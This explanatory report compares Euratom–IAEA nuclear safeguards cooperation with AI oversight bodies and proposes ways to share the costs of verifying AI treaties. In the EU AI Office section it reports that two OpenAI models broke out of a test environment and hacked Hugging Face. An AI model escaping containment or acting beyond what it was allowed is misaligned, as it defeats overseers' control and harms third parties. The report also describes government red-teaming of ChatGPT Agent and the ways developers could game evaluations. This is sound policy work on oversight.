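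The dispute outlasted the reflection group. Mildenstein still counts the state-level approach among the legal uncertainties between Euratom and the IAEA. She cites a paper by Murakami and colleagues, *Beyond NPA and toward Integrated Safeguards in Countries of the European Union*, on whether the 1992 partnership would continue to apply. She dates the paper to 2007, but its number, IAEA-SM-367, appears to belong to the IAEA's 2001 safeguards symposium. If so, the question arose before the additional protocol took effect in the EU.

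Mildenstein argues that the two approaches are compatible because the partnership deals with operators and the state-level approach deals with the country as a whole. She thinks some of the partnership's working arrangements would need revision, and that the Commission should check that treating member states differently does not become discrimination. She is probably right about the law, but in practice both approaches affect who visits a given fuel factory and how often, so officials still have to work this out for each plant.

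### Undeclared material at a Portuguese research centre

In one case the two inspectorates' different powers worked well together. Mildenstein recounts that IAEA inspectors, using complementary access in a member state, found nuclear material that was missing from the accounts. The operator had reported it as used up, discarded or transferred to waste, but it was still on the site, poorly stored. The IAEA passed on the information and took no enforcement action against the state. The Commission then issued a warning to the operator.

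The European Commission's *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802* (2021) identifies the operator as the nuclear research centre of the Instituto Superior Técnico in Portugal. The Commission found that the centre had not sent a correct and complete description of its installation on time, or kept an accounting system that could report all of its nuclear material. The centre had three months to report how it had corrected these failures, and the Commission said it would also carry out its own checks. The published summary of the decision doesn't mention the IAEA, so the connection between the discovery and the warning rests on Mildenstein's account.

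Ordinary accounting checks were unlikely to catch this error. Once the operator had written the material off, the books no longer included it, so an inspector who compared them with the remaining stock would have found no difference. Finding the material required looking in places where nothing in the records suggested it would be. Euratom's inspectors have wide rights of access and might have looked there, but the additional protocol gave the IAEA both the right and a reason to do so.

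The IAEA and the Commission did not repeat each other's work. The IAEA had no convenient way to deal with the operator. It could have taken the matter to its Board of Governors, but that would have been a heavy response to what Mildenstein considers a bookkeeping failure, not a diversion. The Commission could address the research centre directly, set a deadline and threaten stronger sanctions.

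## Who checks AI systems now, and where their work overlaps

No international body inspects AI developers the way the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. Since 2023, governments have set up their own institutes to test AI models. Most can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees. The EU's AI Office is the main exception in the West, because the law lets it demand access.

### The EU AI Office

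The AI Office is part of the European Commission, as Euratom's inspectorate is, and the EU budget pays for it. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, it can demand documents, obtain access to models and evaluate them, order corrections and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office can also evaluate models before release and restrict their sale. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

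The Office has few people to use these powers. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff, a little over a quarter of the number of inspectors Euratom had in 2016. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The same article predicts that enforcement will be driven by complaints until then. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such requests suit a small unit because the company has to do much of the work.

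The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not require developers of general-purpose models to pay for the supervision itself. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission charges the largest online platforms a yearly supervisory fee.

A right of access also helps only if officials know there is something to look at. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

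National authorities in the EU also handle much of the enforcement for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. By March 2026, only eight member states had reportedly told the Commission which office would be their point of contact, although the deadline had passed in August 2025.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British institute (AISI) has far more money than its American counterpart, and it had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, but it has no legal power to make a company share a model. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

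British taxpayers fund the institute. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing to a separate public laboratory for biosecurity, which will receive up to £200 million in credits for using AI models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and accepting them leaves the laboratory partly dependent on two developers. A testing body that accepted similar help would need some protection against a donor that disliked its findings.

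The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the institute's position to change. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), it lists ten gaps in British oversight, including the lack of statutory access to models and of independent verification of companies' safety claims. It also points out that voluntary co-operation doesn't guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

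A British law would solve only part of the problem, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Britain could bar them from selling a model to British customers, but it would have trouble inspecting a model that a company used only at its own offices in California.

### The American centre

The American body, part of the Commerce Department, started as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Companies co-operate with it voluntarily.

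The US centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which implies roughly $80 million for the British institute. The US budget is less than a tenth of what the IAEA spends on nuclear verification, although most of the leading Western AI developers are in the United States. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

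The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some critics fear the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the tech industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money, according to the Associated Press story that ABC News carried. Both could happen, but foreign governments would have less reason to rely on the centre's results, which matters if other countries are supposed to save work by using them.

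### Counterparts in Asia

Japan, Singapore and South Korea opened government-funded institutes in 2024, within existing public research or technology bodies. Singapore designated a university centre it had set up in 2022 with S$50 million of public money as its institute.

The institutes mainly do research and testing, while ministries hold any legal powers. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate and advise companies but contains no penalties. South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, gives its science ministry the power to investigate and provides for fines far smaller than the EU's.

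China has had stronger controls since 2023, requiring companies that offer generative AI to the public to carry out a security assessment and register the service if it could influence public opinion. These checks deal largely with what a model may say, including about politics, so they overlap only partly with British or American tests of whether a model can help with cyber attacks or biological weapons.

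### The network and its joint exercises

An international network of AI safety institutes launched in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. The network has no inspectors of its own and no right to enter a company. Its members contribute their own staff, so their taxpayers pay for the work.

In the first joint exercise, institutes from Britain, the United States and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 to find out whether they would get comparable results from the same model. Institutes repeat each other's work deliberately in this kind of exercise, much as two laboratories might analyse the same uranium sample to compare their methods.

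A second exercise, in early 2025, divided the work by language. Members tested two models in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean and Swahili, and people who knew each language checked the translations and judged the answers. Britain would have to hire Swahili speakers to do what Kenya's team could do with its own staff. A third exercise that year tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber risks. The members published their combined findings.

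These exercises show that the institutes can co-operate on methods, but they provide little evidence about access. Anyone could download the models used in the first two, so the institutes didn't need to ask a company for anything secret.

Several national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. British taxpayers paid to develop it, and each extra user costs them little. Sharing software makes results easier to compare, but an error in it could mislead every institute that uses it.

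### When two governments tested the same model

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing. Later that year their institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published joint reports on both.

The two institutes covered many of the same subjects, such as biology, cyber attacks and software development, but each ran its own tests. For cyber attacks, the Americans used publicly available challenges, and the British added challenges they had developed privately. The second set of tests partly duplicated the first, but it also helped show whether a model could solve challenges it hadn't seen before. A model may have seen the answers to public challenges during training, but it is much less likely to have seen the answers to the private ones.

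In 2025 the work on OpenAI's products was more clearly divided, with American and British government staff working on different problems. According to OpenAI's account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, the American centre looked for ways to hijack ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. The British institute tried to get around the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. OpenAI could then fix the problems each of them found.

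The two bodies worked together again in 2026 to assess Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with other models, partly on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The joint publication shows that they shared results, but not that they saved any work, since each team could have run every test itself.

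Two months later the co-operation broke down for a while. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. The Straits Times reports in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) that the administration reversed the request in October and that access returned after 17 days.

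The delay was short, but it showed how weak the British position is. The British institute had access only through the companies' goodwill, and they suspended it after one request from Washington. By contrast, Germany can't ask a fuel company to keep IAEA inspectors out until Euratom has finished, because the 1973 agreement gives the IAEA its own right to inspect.

Testing in sequence can also lead to more duplication. If American officials test a model for two weeks and don't pass on their methods and results, the British have to start from the beginning instead of concentrating on whatever is missing. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the American centre no longer publishes its results and that the White House has decided not to release its framework for evaluating the most capable models. The two governments may still exchange material privately, but other members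 of the network can't build on tests they know nothing about. Under the New Partnership Approach, by contrast, Euratom and the IAEA first agreed on common methods and then relied on each other's results.

### Proposals for another layer

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI projects. This agency would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and limit how they deployed their models. It would cover only projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, which would keep the number of inspections down. The three leaders didn't say who would pay for the inspections.

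*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. National regulators would license and monitor developers, and the international body would check whether each country's rules and enforcement met a common standard. Members would restrict trade with countries that failed, for instance by refusing to export advanced chips to them or to import products made with their AI.

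Certification would make the international body much cheaper to run, because it would audit perhaps a few dozen regulators and they would oversee the companies. Most of the cost would fall on national governments, or on developers if governments charged them fees. The proposal includes no formula for funding the international body.

An AI certifier that never tested a model or visited a data centre would rely almost entirely on the regulator's honesty. Even a careful regulator might overlook a violation by a company that its government wants to protect, and a similar concern arose in the argument over Euratom.

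Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a national scheme in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading developers would have to assess their risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the laboratories. The government could block dangerous training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

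None of these measures settles who pays the evaluators. If companies choose and pay their own evaluators, they can drop those who cause trouble. Publicly funded evaluators depend on a legislature, which currently gives the American centre $10 million a year. A compulsory levy, which the government would collect and pass on to evaluators it appoints, would prevent companies from dropping evaluators and make evaluators less dependent on the legislature.

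The Commons committee has called for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The convention has no agreed text yet, so it has no funding terms.

### Testing a model and verifying an agreement

Most current work examines how a model behaves. A tester gives it tasks to see whether it can, for example, write a working cyberattack. Verifying an agreement means finding out whether a company or government has kept a promise, which often can't be determined from the model itself.

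Suppose a company promises to submit every model above a certain size for testing. It hands over one model, which passes, and secretly trains a second. Testing the first model, however thoroughly, will not reveal the second, which is the problem the IAEA had in Iraq.

| Question | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Can this model help someone carry out a cyber attack? | Tests of the model |
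| Is the model on sale the same one that evaluators tested? | A digital fingerprint of both versions |
| Did the company wait 90 days before using the model in its own research? | Protected records of who ran the model and when |
| Did the company train another model without declaring it? | Chip inventories, electricity use, records of computing jobs and visits to data centres |

Today's institutes routinely do only the work in the first row. The AI Office comes closest to verification in the wider sense, because it can demand documents to check whether a company is complying with the AI Act. But the Act applies to companies that sell in Europe, and it would not let the United States and China check each other's compliance with a treaty.

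The United States already has an agreement that needs verification. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri list verification among the underdeveloped areas of AI security and suggest that the British institute set a research agenda with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research.

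## How AI verification costs could be divided between regional and international bodies

An agreement to limit some kinds of AI training would raise a problem that Euratom and the IAEA have faced since the 1970s. If the EU and a new international agency both had to check the same data centre, they would have to decide how to divide the work, and each decision would move costs from one budget to the other.

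Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that, after a good deal of preparation, verifying rules on very large training runs would be no harder than problems governments had already managed in nuclear arms control. Baker did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools. Both deal mainly with what inspectors could check rather than how two inspectorates might share the work, so the designs and figures that follow are inferences from the European record.

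### Four ways to inspect one data centre

Suppose an inspection of a European data centre takes 100 inspector-days. Inspectors count the chips, compare the centre's records of large computing jobs with the developer's declaration, and test a model that the developer trained there.

The regional and international bodies could each do the whole job, which would take 200 days in total, with each body paying for 100. The international body would get first-hand evidence on every point, so a government in Washington or Beijing wouldn't have to trust the Europeans. The main risk is that the international body would run short of money or staff and leave other data centres unchecked. Companies may also object to showing their secrets to two sets of inspectors. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it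 feared losing trade secrets, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts.

Alternatively, the regional body could inspect while an international team of the same size watches. This also takes 200 days, split equally between the two bodies, much as at European uranium plants before 1992. The data centre goes through only one set of tests, but the international body gets weaker evidence for the same money. An observer can read the scale when a colleague weighs a container, but can't tell from a model's answers on a screen whether the developer has connected a different, safer model. Observers would need a way to check the model's identity themselves.

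In 1992, Euratom and the IAEA agreed to do each task once and check part of it again. Here the inspection takes 100 days, re-checking a fifth of it takes 20, and planning and comparing results takes 10, for a total of 130. The international body would have its own results for a random sample and the regional body's data for the rest. Re-checking a random fifth would usually miss a single false result. The partners could reduce this risk by always repeating the few most important tests, such as those for help with biological weapons, and choosing the others at random. Both bodies would still get wrong results if they relied on the same faulty test.

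The international body would spend least if it only audited the regional one. Auditors would check who chose the tests, whether inspectors got the access they asked for, and whether the reports match the raw data. If that takes 10 days, the total is 110 days. But the auditors would have no measurements of their own from the data centre, so the regional body could deceive them with neat but false records. In 1992 Hans Blix ruled out delegating the IAEA's tasks to Euratom, and an audit alone would come very close to that.

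| Arrangement | Regional body, days | International body, days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full inspections | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Regional inspection, watched by an equal team | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Regional body does the job, international body re-checks a fifth | 105 | 25 | 130 |
| Each does half and re-checks a fifth of the other's half | 65 | 65 | 130 |
| Regional inspection with an international audit | 100 | 10 | 110 |
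| International body inspects alone | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Each body pays for its own days, so the two 130-day arrangements divide the savings differently. If the regional body does the whole job, it works 5 more days than it would on a separate inspection, while the international body saves 75. With an equal split, each saves 35 days, which negotiators would probably find easier to accept. The region's governments might recover part of the international body's saving through lower dues, but the EU pays only about a fifth of the IAEA's bill.

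The last row applies where the international body has no regional inspectorate it can trust and must do all 100 days itself, four times as many as with a regional partner. Even so, the total is the lowest in the table. Setting up a regional inspectorate just to relieve the international body would take 105 days and save that body 75. Sharing makes sense only where regional inspectors would be at work anyway, as Euratom's were. The EU's AI Office has its own duties under the AI Act, so it probably meets this condition for tests of models sold in Europe. It is less clear whether the Office would ever count chips for its own purposes.

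The figures are also based on re-checking a fifth of the job in a fifth of the time, which may be too optimistic. Suppose half of the 100 days goes on preparation, such as getting secure access and learning how the data centre records its jobs. A second team that needs the same preparation would spend 50 days preparing and 10 on the re-check. The total would rise to 170 days, and more than half of the saving would disappear.

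### Which checks to share

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies the dangers of advanced AI. According to its *Summary* (2026), governments would need to know where AI chips are, how developers use them, and what the resulting systems can do in order to verify limits on AI development.

Counting chips is the part of AI verification most like nuclear accounting, because a chip can carry a unique identifier and a second count should match the first. Baker roughly estimates that inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a violation involving 10,000 to 100,000 chips, out of a deliberately high assumed total of 2.5 billion. By Baker's reckoning, the IAEA checks about 165,000 seals and other items a year, so chip inspectors would make between a third and three and a half times as many checks. The estimate excludes the cost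 of building verification features into the chips. Either a regional or an international inspectorate could do the counting for both.

A second weighing of a container of nuclear material should give the same answer as the first, so it mainly checks the first inspector. But two teams that try to get past an AI model's safeguards may find different flaws, so the second team's work can be useful even if the first was careful and honest. The regional and international bodies could therefore divide up standard tests, but each should make its own open-ended attempts to get past the safeguards.

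Searching for hidden data centres is the hardest work to share. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows the IAEA's distinction between checking that declarations are correct and checking that they are complete. Inspections of declared data centres do little to show that declarations are complete. Baker points out that national intelligence agencies voluntarily give the IAEA tips about secret nuclear sites, and an AI agency would probably need the same help. Governments pay for their own satellites, so part of the cost of verification would not appear in the accounts of either the regional or the international inspectorate.

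### Terms to settle in advance

The 1973 agreement has no formula for dividing the cost of equipment that both inspectorates use, and AI inspectors may share much more equipment. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme that needs special verification hardware in data centres, plus a mutually verified data centre that can run checks without exposing private data. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes continuous remote monitoring as the main method, with on-site inspections as a second layer.

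At first, inspectors' time may still cost more than equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often substitute for technical tools that aren't ready yet. As those tools become available, more of the money will go to equipment, and a rule that each body pays its own staff won't settle who covers much of the total.

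A finance clause should therefore specify who buys and owns shared equipment, and who pays for repairs and security testing. It should also cover computing time, because testing a large model takes up chips the developer could otherwise use. The two bodies could split the initial cost equally and divide running costs by use. If a test facility costs €10 million to build and €2 million a year to run, and the regional body accounts for three quarters of its use, that body would pay €5 million at the start and €1.5 million a year.

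A ceiling on inspection effort protects developers from unlimited visits and gives the inspectorates' funders some idea of the largest possible bill. At plutonium plants, the European ceiling rises with the square root of the amount of material. To take an invented example, an AI version might allow 10 × √C inspector-days a year, where C is the number of chips in thousands. A data centre with 100,000 chips would then get at most 100 inspector-days, and one with 400,000 at most 200. Any real formula would go out of date as chips improved, so officials should be able to change the figures without a new treaty.

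The European ceilings count only days on which an inspector has access to the plant. An AI ceiling should also count remote sessions, because inspectors could otherwise occupy a company's engineers for months without using any of the allowed days.

The IAEA accepted lower limits on how much it could inspect in Europe on condition that Euratom kept inspecting and reporting. An AI agreement could let the international body rely on a regional one only while the regional body keeps enough qualified inspectors and hands over its raw results. The international body should also stop relying on the regional one if a government can block the regional body's inspections, or if re-checks of its work keep finding errors.

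In the illustration, if the international body stopped relying on the regional body's work, its own work would rise from 25 days to 100 per job. With 20 such jobs a year, it would suddenly need 1,500 more inspector-days, or about 15 people who each spend 100 days a year on inspections. It would need a reserve fund or a clause that makes the region pay for the extra work.

Ending reliance automatically would be safer than leaving the decision to a body like the Liaison Committee, because no official would have to accuse a partner. Andersson Sundén and colleagues make a similar argument for inspections that unusual computing activity triggers automatically. They observe that governments have tended not to demand challenge inspections, which investigate a suspected violation, when the suspect has a powerful protector.

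Euratom and the IAEA inspected European plants together for about 15 years before committing to common methods for each type of plant. AI inspectorates could use common methods from the start, but those methods would have to be developed first. Krawec notes that formal standards for verifying AI development do not yet exist, and suggests an international research initiative to develop them, perhaps within the Global Partnership on AI.

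Krawec's most practical proposal is a public database of company announcements, research papers, patents and chip shipments, modelled on one that the IAEA uses. Building it requires no consent from developers, and every inspectorate could use the same copy. It would also give the international body some evidence that did not come from its regional partner. Each inspectorate should still keep some tests private, because a developer that knew every test could train its models to pass them.

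**Short-notice visits.** The 1973 agreement, as published by the IAEA, normally requires at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week's notice for most other sites. Euratom may send its own inspectors along, provided they don't delay the visit. That condition supports the IAEA's position in the unresolved dispute over whether the IAEA may inspect without Euratom.

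Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid this dispute by agreeing that international inspectors may start without the regional body. The regional body could still join them and would receive a copy of the evidence. It would then have less need to keep inspectors on stand-by.

Even a few hours' notice may be too much at a data centre. Moving plutonium takes time and may leave traces, whereas an operator can stop a computing job in seconds. Surprise visits would therefore work only alongside records that the operator can't alter. Some sites will also be too sensitive for ordinary access. For these, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would allow more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Rules for sensitive documents could follow the 1973 agreement, which lets the IAEA examine a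 plant's design on Community premises, without taking a copy away, if the Community considers it especially sensitive.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

AI has no agreed equivalent of the effective kilogram. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 jurisdictions define the general-purpose models their rules cover, but only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold. The other 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces.

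A trigger also can't be used to scale inspections as the effective kilogram can. It shows whether the rules cover a model, but not whether one model needs ten times as much inspection as another. Negotiators could base the ceiling on chips, which are easier to count than capabilities. But as training methods improve, the same number of chips can produce a more capable model, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays much the same.

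*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that checking what an AI system can do requires an inspector as capable as the system, whereas an inspector can measure plutonium without being able to build a reactor. This claim seems too strong for tests with a known right answer, and it doesn't apply to counting chips. It is more convincing for open-ended testing, where an inspector has to think of what the system might do.

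Skilled AI inspectors will be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers working on the most advanced AI at perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. Even the bottom of the engineers' range is almost four times the top of the inspectors'. AI inspectorates would therefore have a stronger reason to share work than Euratom and the IAEA had, but they would also compete for the same few people.

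AI inspection methods would also become outdated much faster. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Almost three years after signing the New Partnership Approach, Euratom and the IAEA had not yet put it into practice at every type of plant. At that pace, hardly anyone would still be using a model by the time AI inspectors agreed on how to test it. The inspectors could still copy the partnership's practice of keeping technical methods in working papers that officials can revise on their own.

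The institutions would take time to build as well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps. Baker suggests starting with a limited system that governments can expand quickly when they have the political will, since the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. This is sensible, but it took the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme to bring about one of the largest expansions of IAEA powers.

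A more serious problem is that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Neither country belongs to a supranational inspectorate, so a European arrangement couldn't cover what these companies do at home.

A deal between the United States and China would probably rely on the two countries inspecting each other rather than on a regional or international body. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements. In 58 of the 61 bilateral ones, the parties inspected each other. The 99 mechanisms come from only 31 agreements, so many of them are not separate decisions. Still, the pattern fits the best-known case, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

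If the United States and China inspected each other in this way, each would pay for the full 100 days of every job in the other's territory, with no regional body to share the cost. An international body might still be useful if one side suspected the other of cheating. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions ran 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms, but only 21% of mechanisms overall.

An international agency could try to rely on American and Chinese national inspectors instead, but they would be less independent than Euratom's, because a government might be able to hide a violation just by ordering its inspectors to do so. In such countries the international body should plan to do close to the full 100 days itself. If it set its dues as the IAEA does, the United States and China would be its largest funders, so the two countries that most needed inspecting could weaken the inspectorate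 by paying late.

### Whether re-checking could become cheaper

AI tests are easier to repeat than uranium measurements, because a second tester needs only access to the same model, with the same questions and settings, rather than a physical sample. If the regional body's tests ran automatically, the international body could repeat all of them instead of a fifth, using a few days of staff time and paying for the computing. In the illustration, cutting the re-check from 20 days to 5 would lower the total from 130 days to 115.

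Shared logs could also save time. Baker suggests that chips could keep a record of their activity that shows any tampering. Both inspectorates could then study the same record in their own offices, without sending two teams to the data centre. Software could help inspectors read these logs faster, as the Joint Research Centre's tool already does with Euratom's camera recordings.

But an exact repeat of a test also repeats any mistake in its design. It can show that the regional body reported its results honestly, but not that it chose the right test. Logs also can't cover undeclared chips. If the logs and the chip count disagreed, inspectors might have to count everything again. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* quotes the IAEA's description of the equivalent step at a nuclear plant as "time consuming and costly".

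The international body should therefore spend some of the time it saves on its own tests. If it used 10 of the 15 saved days, the total would be 125 days, still fewer than before, and it would have some evidence that did not depend on the regional body's choice of tests.
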